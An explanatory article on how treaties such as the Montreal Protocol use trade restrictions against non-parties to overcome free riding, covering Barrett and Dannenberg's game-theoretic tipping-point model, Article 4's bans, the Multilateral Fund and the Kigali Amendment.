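# Trade restrictions on non-parties as a way to bring states into a treaty

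## Why states stay outside treaties, and what a trade restriction changes

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. No world government can make a state sign, and a state that has signed can usually withdraw after giving notice. Where many states share a problem, a state that stays outside the treaty may enjoy most of its benefits without contributing anything. For this reason, some treaties include a non-party trade restriction, which requires parties (the states bound by the treaty) to ban or limit certain trade with non-parties (other states). The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and bars its parties from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the CITES convention on endangered species have similar rules.

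### Free riding in a world of five states

An intact ozone layer is a global public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can withhold from any state, even one that did not help produce it. A state that enjoys the benefit without sharing the cost is free riding.

A small example, with numbers from Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), shows why this is hard to stop. Five identical states each decide whether to cut their pollution. A state that cuts gives each of the five, including itself, a benefit of 2, while a state that refuses keeps 5 for itself. Each state gets 10 if all five cut and 5 if none does, so they are better off all cutting. But if the other four are cutting, the fifth gets 10 by cutting and 13 by refusing. If no other state is cutting, it gets 2 by cutting and 5 by refusing. A state always gets 3 more by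 refusing, whatever the others do.

This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. A government can fine people who break its laws. But as Barrett explained in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), no third party can enforce a bargain between countries, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must find it worthwhile to join and to stay.

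Signing a treaty helps a little. In this example, the members decide together and cut only if that leaves them better off than before. Two members would get 4 each by cutting, which is less than the 5 they get when nobody cuts, so they don't cut. Three would get 6 each, so they do. None of the three wants to leave, because the remaining two would then stop cutting and the leaver would drop back to 5. But no state wants to be the fourth member, because it would get 8 by joining and 11 by staying out while the other three cut. So the treaty stays at three members, and in this example it would do so even if there were fifty states. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports the same ceiling for a standard family of climate models, though coalitions can be larger when the models allow for investment in technology and for treaties of varying length.

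Barrett thinks states cannot credibly threaten to punish a free rider by going back to polluting. Game theorists have proved that such threats can sustain full cooperation among sufficiently patient players who deal with each other repeatedly. In his view, this result misleads when applied to treaties because it assumes that the parties cannot renegotiate, and they often do. The punishing states would hurt themselves by polluting again, so they would rather strike a new deal. With three or more players, full cooperation may be impossible.

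Treaties can still attract many members if they ask little of them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia were then outside the United Nations' framework convention on climate change, and that every member was complying with it. But the convention did not require anyone to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a further treaty under the same convention, did require cuts from some states, and the United States stayed out. China and India joined on terms that left their emissions unlimited. A treaty can therefore have many members and still leave a great deal of free riding, with every party doing too little.

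Not every outsider is a free rider. A state may contribute to an environmental harm but gain nothing from preventing it. A threat might still make such a state join, but Barrett doubts that this would be fair unless the states that do benefit pay its costs. The prisoners' dilemma may also describe some policies poorly. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries' climate efforts are positively correlated over time, whereas simple free riding would have each state do less as others do more. Melnick attributes this to states learning from one another whether a green transition is worthwhile at home. The example of the five states fits best where cutting is clearly a cost to the state that does it.

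### Making it pay to join when others do

Some shared problems are easier to solve because they are coordination games, also called assurance games, in which a state does better by joining if enough others join and by staying out if too few do. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* models China and the United States each choosing between restricting emissions and carrying on as usual, and shows that the choice can be either kind of game, depending on how each state values the outcomes. A disaster threshold can be one reason it is a coordination game. If a large emitter is confident that enough others will cut emissions, its own cut may be what keeps the world from crossing the threshold, and then it wants to cut. But *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that this works badly when nobody knows where the threshold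 is.

Treaty-makers can also build a coordination game on purpose, and trade is the natural material. Nobody can shut a single state out of the ozone layer, but shutting a single state out of a market is easy. Go back to the five states and suppose that free trade with any one partner is worth 3. Left alone, trade gives each state 12 on top of whatever it gets from the pollution game. Now suppose that the treaty's members stop trading freely with non-members, and that non-members retaliate, meaning that they impose restrictions in return. Trade across the line is then worth nothing to either side. With these numbers, which Barrett and Dannenberg also used, one state's total looks like this:

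| Other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade left alone: this state joins | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Trade left alone: this state stays out | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Trade restricted: this state joins | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade restricted: this state stays out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without the trade restriction, a state's payoff is always 3 higher if it stays out. With the restriction, it does better by staying out if at most two other states join, and by joining if three or more do. The tipping point, the number of other members above which a state does better by joining, is therefore between two and three.

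The last column shows that when all five states are in, each gets 22, the same as if they all cut pollution under a treaty with no trade rule, because nobody is outside and so no trade stops. The restriction changes only what a deserter would get, which falls from 25 to 13. Cutting pollution still costs as much as before and, considered alone, is still a prisoners' dilemma, but the decision to join has become a coordination game. *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures* (2024), an Oman Observer article by Barrett and two other economists, Noah Kaufman and Joseph Stiglitz, describes the same idea as feedback, in which the pressure on the remaining states grows as more take part.

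In the first column, a state that joins alone gets 2, the worst result in the table, because it has cut its pollution and lost all its trade. The restriction makes full membership possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every state expects the others to stay out, none will join, and that outcome is as stable as full membership.

Many treaties address this problem with a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until a set number or share of states has ratified it. *Reaching for the Threshold (2025)*, an article on how such clauses affect ratification, presents them as an answer to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. In the example, a clause that delays the treaty until it has enough members to pass the tipping point removes the danger of joining first. The signatories owe nothing and lose nothing if too few states sign, and once enough have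 signed, the rest want to join.

The clause is not enough on its own. The Kyoto Protocol had one, but Barrett judged that it did little to change anybody's behaviour. The table suggests why. Without a trade restriction, a clause set at three members could get the treaty started, but the fourth and fifth states would still be better off outside.

### Stopping leakage and raising the payoff of joining

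A state outside a treaty can also make the problem worse. If the parties close their factories for some chemical while people still want to buy it, factories may open in non-parties. This movement of a restricted activity from parties to non-parties is called leakage. If only some states joined a climate treaty, non-parties could make steel or cement with cheap energy that the treaty does not control. Their goods would gain an advantage over the same goods made by parties, and production would shift. Fear of this was one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol.

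Leakage gives parties a reason to restrict trade apart from recruiting other states. For climate change, Barrett describes a measure aimed only at leakage. Importers would pay a border tax equal to the domestic price of emissions times the emissions released in making the product, and exporters would get a matching rebate. Domestic and foreign producers would then compete on equal terms. The tax is hard to calculate because identical products from the same country may differ greatly in the emissions released to make them. A non-party could also keep free riding, and would lose only the extra business it had gained through leakage.

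A trade restriction meant to persuade an outsider to join the treaty can be much cruder. It has to cost the outsider more than the outsider gains by free riding, but it need not match the emissions in any particular shipment. The United Nations (1996) described this purpose of treaty trade measures as making the costs of not joining higher than those of joining.

A measure against leakage succeeds by staying in force for as long as there are states outside the treaty, while a measure meant to bring states in succeeds most fully when every state has joined. A single rule can serve both purposes, and the people who write it may disagree about which they intended. Duncan Brack, a historian of the ozone treaty's trade rules, found that its negotiators, looking back, disagreed about this. Some thought the main aim had been to get states to join, while others saw that as a side effect of controls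 meant to keep industry from migrating.

The purposes also depend on each other. Cutting off trade normally hurts the side that does it, so outsiders may doubt the threat. But if the restricted trade also causes leakage, which offsets some of the parties' own efforts, they have something to gain by cutting it off. Barrett argues that leakage, although it makes free riding worse, also helped deter it because it was mainly what made the Montreal Protocol's trade threat credible.

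### Penalties, sanctions and preferences

Restricting trade with non-parties is different from punishing a member that breaks the rules. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that administers the main global trade agreements, and won. When the United States kept the tariffs, the EU prepared its own on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida. These were due to start in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date. Barrett treats this as a model of enforcement that works, but it was enforcement against a WTO member that had broken a promise. A non-party trade restriction is harder to defend because it falls on a state that made no such promise. It also raises the question, absent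 from the steel case, of who decides what a state that has agreed to nothing ought to do.

Penalties for breaking a treaty's rules cannot work for long if states can leave or stay out without penalty. Kyoto's compliance system required a state that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes to make up 130 tonnes in the following period. But the state had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could hold out for a generous one or decline to join the next agreement. A trade restriction also has to cover members who cheat, because otherwise states would have an incentive to join and then ignore the treaty.

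Barrett thinks that once states have a strong reason to join a treaty, getting them to comply takes very little extra work. The worst a member can do is behave exactly as it would outside the treaty, so a threat large enough to keep it in should also be large enough to make it comply. Harstad sees compliance as potentially the harder problem. A state decides once whether to join but every day whether to cheat, and if it cheats, it can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Both can be right about different treaties, because Barrett's argument holds where cheating is easy to see and weakens where a state can hide it.

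Ordinary economic sanctions also differ from non-party trade restrictions. One government or a group of them picks a target, often over a war or human rights abuses, and decides for itself what would be enough to end the measures. A non-party trade restriction is a standing rule, written in advance, that applies to every outsider, and an outsider can escape it by joining the treaty. Some treaties also exempt outsiders that show they meet the same standards, as de Anzizu (2023) notes of the Montreal Protocol in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz similarly contrast trade rules within a treaty with tariffs or regulations that one power imposes on foreign producers unilaterally, which they expect to provoke retaliation. Outsiders may also retaliate against a treaty's restrictions if they regard the treaty as unfair.

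A preferential trade agreement rewards its members, who lower tariffs on one another's goods and leave those on outsiders' goods unchanged. Outsiders may lose some sales, but that is incidental. In what Barrett and Dannenberg call a "coercive trade agreement", members raise barriers against outsiders in order to harm them, and leave trade among themselves unchanged. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (Tarr, 2026) proposes an agreement of this second kind, whose members would put high tariffs and export taxes on trade with non-members in carbon-intensive goods. Tariffs among most states are already low, so lowering them further would offer little reward, but raising them could still do a lot of damage.

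### A threat that nobody has to carry out

Like the EU's tariffs on Florida citrus, which never took effect, a restriction on non-parties is valuable as a threat. Barrett reasons that if the threat is credible and large enough, states join and the parties never have to carry it out. If the parties are constantly restricting trade with a large group of outsiders, they may still reduce leakage, but the restriction has failed to bring those states in. The question is therefore when the threat brings in enough states that the parties don't need to carry it out.

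It is hard to make a threat both severe and credible. It has to be severe to outweigh the gain from free riding, but a more severe threat tends to do more harm to the states that must carry it out, which makes it less believable. Somebody also has to get membership past the tipping point first. Even when states do join, it is hard to prove that the threat was the reason. Barrett holds that under Montreal the threat alone was enough to change behaviour. But when a restriction is never used, states may have joined because of the threat or for other reasons, such as money, cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals, or concern about skin cancer.

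## The treaty text: how the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1987 it covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam and to clean circuit boards, and three halons, which were used to put out fires. Parties promised to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production and consumption of the halons. At later meetings, they agreed to phase out these chemicals completely and added more to the treaty.

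Article 4 sets the rules for trade with non-parties. The original wording, in *Article 4* from 1987 by the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, has eight short paragraphs. The current wording, in the Secretariat's *Article 4* with all its amendments, has ten. It is much longer because several paragraphs repeat the same rule for different groups of chemicals, each with its own starting date.

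### Bans on the chemicals themselves

The first paragraph of Article 4 requires parties to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties, so a factory in a non-party loses its customers in party states. The second requires parties to ban exports of the chemicals to non-parties, so a non-party that doesn't make them loses its suppliers in party states. The dates below come from the treaty and from the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by an organisation of mostly wealthy states.

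| Chemicals | Import ban starts | Export ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Within a year of the 1997 amendment taking effect | Same |
| HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs | January 2004 | January 2004 |
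| HFCs, substitutes that do not harm ozone | January 2033 | January 2033 |

The parties took longer to decide about HCFCs and methyl bromide. In 1993, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/20*, they asked their technical panel whether banning trade in these chemicals would be feasible and what effects it would have. The last paragraph of Article 4 gave them until January 1996 to consider such bans.

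The 1987 export ban applied only to developing-country parties, which could not export the chemicals to non-parties from January 1993. Industrial countries, the main producers, could still sell to non-parties. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 extended the ban to every party.

### Counting exports against the seller

The way the 1987 treaty counted consumption did put some pressure on industrial exporters. Talks on limiting CFCs had started in 1981 and moved slowly. The United States, which had already banned CFCs in most aerosols, wanted limits on particular uses, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. The negotiators agreed to limit both production and consumption so that neither region would gain a commercial advantage.

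The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so each tonne exported lowers that figure. Under Article 3, however, from 1 January 1993 a party may no longer subtract its exports to non-parties.

Suppose a country with a consumption limit of 70 tonnes makes 100 tonnes, imports none, and sells 20 to a party and 10 to a non-party. Its consumption is 70 tonnes under the old count but 80 under the new one. To meet the limit, it can produce 10 tonnes less and either stop selling to the non-party or keep selling and use less at home. It can also persuade the non-party's government to ratify the treaty, which would return its count to 70 without any cuts. According to the OECD, the negotiators designed the rule to make exporters persuade non-parties to join.

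The original export ban may have covered only developing countries because they had ten extra years before the limits applied to them. A rule that raised their counted consumption would therefore have had little effect on them, and an outright ban was a simpler way to stop them from supplying non-parties.

The counting rule hardly had time to work on its own, because the London Amendment took effect in August 1992 and its export ban on the main CFCs and halons began on the same day as the new count. If the rule made exporters press their customers to join, it must have done so mostly before 1993, as exporters saw that selling to a non-party would soon use up their own allowance.

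### Products that contain the chemicals, and products made with them

A non-party that could not sell CFCs to parties might still sell them refrigerators containing CFCs. The third paragraph of Article 4 therefore required the parties to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and to ban importing them from non-parties. Any party could opt out by objecting to the list.

For the main CFCs and halons, the parties drew up a list that covered air conditioners for cars and trucks, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected had a year to impose the ban.

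The parties never drew up product lists for the chemicals added in 1990 and 1992. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before the product bans could begin. The main producers had also joined by then, and the parties decided that policing the few remaining non-parties would do too little for the ozone layer to justify the effort.

The fourth paragraph covered products made with the chemicals but not containing them. In the 1980s this meant a very wide range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The paragraph only required the parties to determine within five years whether a ban on these goods was feasible and, if it was, to draw up another list.

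The parties' technical panel reported in 1993 that a laboratory could find traces of the chemicals in some goods, but only at great expense, and would find none in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. The panel concluded that the cost of detecting such small amounts far outweighed the benefit. The parties agreed, and in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* they ruled that a ban on such goods was "not feasible" at that stage. They also asked the panel to review the question regularly, so a ban remains formally possible, though the OECD thought it unlikely.

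Until 1993, however, electronics exporters could not know whether the parties would adopt the wider ban. South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992, while the ban was still possible, although the OECD lists six other reasons that South Korea and other countries had for joining. The threat to these exports was therefore a reason for concern before anyone had checked whether customs officers could enforce the ban.

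### Technology and export credit

Under the fifth and sixth paragraphs of Article 4, parties must discourage exports to non-parties of technology for producing or using the chemicals. They must not give new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them.

These rules are weaker than the bans on the chemicals, because a government can say it discouraged a sale that went ahead anyway. Under the amended text, governments must discourage such sales "to the fullest practicable extent", which is stronger but still not a ban. The rule on credits is firmer, but it covers only new government support and does not stop a private firm from selling a plant with its own money.

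The seventh paragraph exempts equipment for recycling, containing or destroying the chemicals, and technology for developing alternatives, so non-parties can still buy these to reduce their pollution.

### Non-parties that comply, and parties that skip an amendment

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets parties trade with a non-party that submits the same data as parties do, if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits on the chemicals and with Article 4 itself. The non-party must therefore restrict its own trade with other non-parties. The 1987 version allowed only imports from such a state, and the current one also allows exports to it.

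The exemption makes the restriction fairer, because a state that met these conditions would not be free riding and there would be no reason to punish it. It also leaves no easy way around the restriction. An exempt state would bear all the costs of membership without a vote at the meetings and, if it were a developing country, without the financial help that members can receive, so it would have little reason to stay outside the treaty.

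The ninth paragraph, which was not in the 1987 text, deals with states that join the treaty but not its later amendments. The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a decision that binds all of them, but adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Without the ninth paragraph, a state could join the 1987 treaty, keep full access to trade, and ignore the limits on chemicals added since.

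Paragraph nine closes this gap by treating a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. For example, a country that ratified the original treaty but not the Copenhagen Amendment could trade CFCs, but not HBFCs, with the other parties. When the OECD wrote its review in 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment. More than half of the parties were therefore non-parties for the chemicals that the Copenhagen Amendment controlled.

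Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Protocol, so the trade restriction no longer applies to any of them for the original CFCs and halons. It can still affect states that have not accepted the controls on newer chemicals.

Parties that break the rules get gentler treatment than states that never joined. When Latvia, Lithuania and Russia failed to meet their limits in the 1990s, the other parties recommended international financial help. In 1997 the parties rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with any party that failed to set up a licensing system for imports and exports. But they agreed that a party still producing a chemical after its phase-out deadline must stop exporting used and recycled stocks of it, mainly because smugglers were passing off new CFCs as recycled ones.

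### The threshold for starting

Article 16 contains the treaty's minimum participation clause. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after the ratifying states met both conditions. Enough states ratified in time for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989.

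The second condition was harder to meet. Eleven small consumers could have satisfied a simple head count, but their refusal to trade with non-parties would have had little effect. In the OECD's table of twenty large and medium consumers, the United States consumed 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, and the European Community 343,000, together about 62 per cent of the table's total. The treaty could not have entered into force without at least one of them. If either had stayed out, nearly every other large consumer would have had to ratify.

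A non-party would therefore face a group that included much of the world market from the first day. The amendments that the OECD reviewed needed 20 ratifications instead of eleven but had no condition about consumption, and by then the treaty already had its large members.

### What else joining brought

Developing countries used little of the chemicals in the 1980s, but expected to use much more as their people bought refrigerators. They had done little to cause the problem and were reluctant to accept limits. Article 5 therefore allowed a developing country to delay its cuts for ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person and stayed below that level.

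The limit hardly constrained the poorest countries. India consumed 2,390 tonnes in 1986, or about 3 grams for each of its nearly 800 million people. It could have increased its use a hundredfold and stayed within the limit.

The grace period also made the export ban a more effective threat. A developing country without its own CFC factories could keep buying CFCs for years if it joined, and the treaty let industrial countries produce extra to supply it. If it stayed out, its suppliers in the treaty had to stop selling to it.

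Even so, few developing countries joined at first. The OECD names Mexico as the main exception before 1990 and reports that China and India said they would join only if they received enough money. These two countries had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, and growth in their consumption could have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere. At the London meeting in 1990, after hard negotiations, the parties agreed to set up what became the Multilateral Fund.

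The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. Industrial countries pay into it on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and the money must be in addition to other aid. They first agreed on $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus another $80 million once China and India joined. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the parties had agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years.

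Article 5 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive. If these fall short, a country can notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply, and the other parties cannot start the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the case. Industrial countries also promised to transfer technology on "fair and most favourable conditions". Developing countries had asked for non-commercial terms, and the two sides were still arguing about this in 1997.

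The OECD thinks that the Fund and the trade restriction worked together. In its view, the Fund's money brought in China and India, which left non-parties with so few trading partners that almost every other country then had an interest in joining too. This fits the tipping model, but it is the OECD's interpretation of the order of events. The OECD did not measure how much the Fund and the trade restriction each contributed, and said that nobody could.

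Substitutes also helped. Industry had said that no affordable alternatives existed, but in October 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years given the right incentives. The negotiators finished the treaty eleven months later. Substitutes turned out to be cheaper than expected, and some users needed no replacement chemical at all. Texas Instruments redesigned its production to reduce the need to clean circuit boards, and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs.

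Cheap substitutes make the effect of the trade restriction harder to assess. A ban on CFC exports to non-parties harms them less when they can buy substitutes, but they also have less to gain from staying out of the treaty. A country may have joined mainly because giving up CFCs no longer cost very much.

### What the negotiators wanted

Brack found that the negotiators later disagreed about whether Article 4 was mainly meant to bring states into the treaty or to keep industry from moving to non-parties. The OECD gives both purposes but puts participation first, and treats relocation as the problem that remains if some states stay out.

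The treaty text contains evidence for both views. The export ban looks like pressure to join, because refusing to sell CFCs to a country does not stop a factory from moving there and may even give the country a reason to build one. Before South Korea joined, its production rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990. It could probably have become self-sufficient, and an export ban alone would soon have put no pressure on it to join.

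The import bans and the rules on technology and credit fit the other purpose better. The rules make it harder to build a factory in a non-party, and the bans make it less profitable to run one, since it cannot sell to the parties. The exemption for non-parties that comply also suggests that some negotiators cared more about what states did than about whether they joined.

In practice, the goals of bringing states into the treaty and preventing companies from relocating were hard to separate. A company can escape the treaty by moving only if there is a non-party to move to, so anything that brings states in also helps prevent relocation. The OECD found very few documented cases of factories moving to escape the limits. The trade restriction may have deterred companies from moving, or there may have been too few non-parties left that were worth moving to.

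### The Kigali Amendment

Some of the substitutes caused new problems. HCFCs still harm the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs. HFCs do not harm it, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 world consumption of them was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent, with final deadlines ranging from 2036 for most industrial countries to 2047 for some developing ones.

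The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) extends the import and export bans of Article 4 to HFCs from 1 January 2033, provided that at least 70 parties have ratified it. Its limits on HFCs took effect on 1 January 2019, after at least 20 parties had ratified. By 2033, even the developing countries with the latest deadlines are due to have made their first cut in HFCs.

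The HFC rules are also narrower than the original ones. The amendment adds HFCs to the paragraphs on chemicals and on technology and credit, but not to those on products. The Protocol's definition of a controlled substance leaves out chemicals inside a manufactured product, unless the product is a container for transport or storage. A country outside the amendment could therefore still export air conditioners filled with HFCs to parties after 2033. But it could no longer buy HFCs in bulk from parties, for instance to fill new equipment or repair old equipment, or sell parties any bulk HFCs it makes.

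In October 2026, the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reported that 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties, with more than 92 per cent of the world's population, had ratified the amendment. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) put the number at 176 by 18 November, which meant 22 parties had not ratified. They include countries at war or recovering from it, such as Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen, but also Iran, Kazakhstan and two very rich states, Monaco and Qatar.

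All 176 parties to the Kigali Amendment ratified it more than six years before its trade bans begin. They may have acted early because they expected the bans, but developing countries could also get money from the Multilateral Fund, and many governments wanted to slow climate change. Any state still outside the amendment on 1 January 2033 will be unable to buy HFCs from any party, unless a meeting of the parties finds that the state is complying anyway.

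## Theory: how a trade restriction creates a tipping point

The Montreal Protocol combined a ban on trade with non-parties and a minimum participation clause, which kept the treaty from taking effect until its members made up most of the market. Barrett modelled this combination in a 1997 article, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*. He showed that the threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has such a clause. When this works, every state joins, so no state has to impose the sanctions.

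Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) examines how far states can cooperate without such a threat. In its model, states can renegotiate, so full cooperation lasts only if the other states would do no better by continuing to cooperate after one of them deserts.

Suppose that each state's cut in pollution gives every state a benefit of 1. With 200 states, a cut has to cost at least 199, or the other 199 would still gain by cutting if one state left. It also has to cost less than 200, or nobody would gain from full cooperation. Each state therefore bears a cost of at least 199 for a benefit of 200. With three states, the cost has to be at least 2 and less than 3, so a state can bear a cost of as little as 2 for a benefit of 3. Barrett concludes that all the world's states can sustain full cooperation this way only when they have little to gain from it. When they have more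 to gain, a treaty needs another way to deter free riders, such as Montreal's trade sanctions.

### Two games to join together

Barrett and Dannenberg built a simpler model of the same idea, and it shows exactly where the tipping point comes from. There are N identical states, and each trades with every other. Any state can put a tariff on any partner. What a state gets from trading with one partner depends on what the two of them do:

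| | Partner charges no tariff | Partner charges a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **This state charges no tariff** | b | d |
| **This state charges a tariff** | a | c |

The four payoffs rank a > b > c > d. A state therefore does better by charging a tariff whatever its partner does, since a exceeds b and c exceeds d. But both states would rather have free trade (b each) than a trade war (c each), so trade between two states is also a prisoners' dilemma.

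The trade dilemma is much easier to escape than one with many players, because it involves only two states. A state that faces a new tariff can respond with a tariff on that partner alone. Five states form ten separate pairs, and the two states in each pair can enforce free trade between themselves. In the model, a state that joins a free-trade agreement gains b − c for every member it can now trade with freely, so every state joins.

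Pollution has no such pairs. Let β be the benefit that one state's cut gives to each state, including itself, and let α be what a state keeps by refusing to cut. If k other states cut, a state gets:

- β(k + 1) by cutting
- α + βk by refusing

A state is always better off by α − β if it refuses to cut. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so that each state wants to free ride, and smaller than βN, so that all would be better off if all cut. In the five-state example, α is 5 and β is 2, so a state gains 3 by free riding.

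In his slides *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, Barrett asks: if states manage to cooperate on trade but not on the climate, why not make trade cooperation depend on climate cooperation?

### If outsiders could not retaliate

Suppose first that the treaty's members cut pollution, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else, and that outsiders have to put up with it. If k other states are members, a state gets:

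- β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − k − 1) by joining
- α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + dk by staying out

A member gets b from each of the k other members and a from each outsider, because members tax outsiders and outsiders do not tax them back. An outsider gets b from each other outsider and only d from each member.

The resulting game depends on how the free-riding gain, α − β, compares with two gains from trade. A lone member gains (a − b)(N − 1) by imposing tariffs on everybody else. The last outsider gains (b − d)(N − 1) by joining and escaping everybody else's tariffs.

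| Game | Lone member's gain from taxing everybody | Last outsider's gain from escaping tariffs | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | Less than α − β | Less than α − β | Nobody |
| Chicken | More than α − β | Less than α − β | Some states |
| Coordination | Less than α − β | More than α − β | Everybody or nobody |
| Cooperation | More than α − β | More than α − β | Everybody |

In the chicken game, the first members do well because they have many outsiders to tax. As membership grows, fewer outsiders are left, and at some point the next state would rather free ride and pay the tariffs than join.

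The cooperation game is the one a treaty-maker would hope for, because each state does better by joining whatever it thinks the others will do. Suppose, for illustration, that for each of the same five states, free trade is worth 3 per partner (b = 3), taxing a partner who does not respond is worth 4 (a = 4), and facing a partner's tariff without responding is worth −1 (d = −1). If no other state joins, a state gets 18 by joining and 17 by staying out. If the other four join, it gets 22 by joining and 9 by staying out. The treaty therefore doesn't need a minimum participation clause.

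Outsiders, however, gain by retaliating. Once the members have put tariffs on a state's goods, it gets d from each of them, but it would get c, which is more, if it taxed their goods in return. William Nordhaus, the economist who proposed a "climate club" of this kind in 2015, assumed that all states would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that such a promise is not credible, because a state holds back from tariffs only when it expects its partner to do the same. They also point out that Nordhaus found his results with a computer algorithm, so when it arrives at full membership, one can't tell whether that was the only stable outcome or whether an empty club would also have been stable.

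### Deriving the tipping point

Now let outsiders retaliate. Trade between a member and an outsider is worth c to both of them, and the payoffs become:

- β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − k − 1) by joining
- α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + ck by staying out

The trade restriction splits the world into two trading blocs. A state that joins keeps free trade with the k members and loses it with the N − k − 1 outsiders, while a state that stays out does the reverse. If trade were all that mattered, a state would choose the bigger bloc, and the tipping point would be half of the other states, or (N − 1)/2.

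But staying out also brings the free-riding gain of α − β, so the members' bloc has to be bigger than half by enough to make up for that. Each time another state moves from the outsiders to the members, joining becomes worth b − c more and staying out becomes worth b − c less. The comparison therefore shifts by 2(b − c) per state, and the number of extra members needed is the free-riding gain divided by that amount. The tipping point is:

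k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

The payoff of joining minus the payoff of staying out is (b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) − (α − β). Setting this to zero and solving for k gives the same formula.

The formula is only useful if k comes out below N − 1, the number of other states that exist. That requires:

(b − c)(N − 1) > α − β

The left side is what a state would lose if it went from free trade with everybody to a trade war with everybody. If this loss is smaller than the gain from free riding, even the last outsider prefers to stay out. The game is then still a prisoners' dilemma, and a trade restriction does not bring more states into the treaty.

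Barrett and Dannenberg work through two cases, both with five states, α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0. When free trade with a partner is worth 3, as in the earlier example, the tipping point is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5 other members. When it is worth 1, the tipping point rises to 2 + 3/2 = 3.5.

| Other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3: joins | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| b = 3: stays out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
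| b = 3: advantage of joining | −15 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| b = 1: joins | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| b = 1: stays out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| b = 1: advantage of joining | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Each additional member raises a state's gain from joining by 6 when b is 3, but by only 2 when b is 1. When b is 1, a state therefore wants to join only if all four others are in, and even then it gains just 1. Below b = 0.75 the condition fails, and a state would stay out even if all four others had joined.

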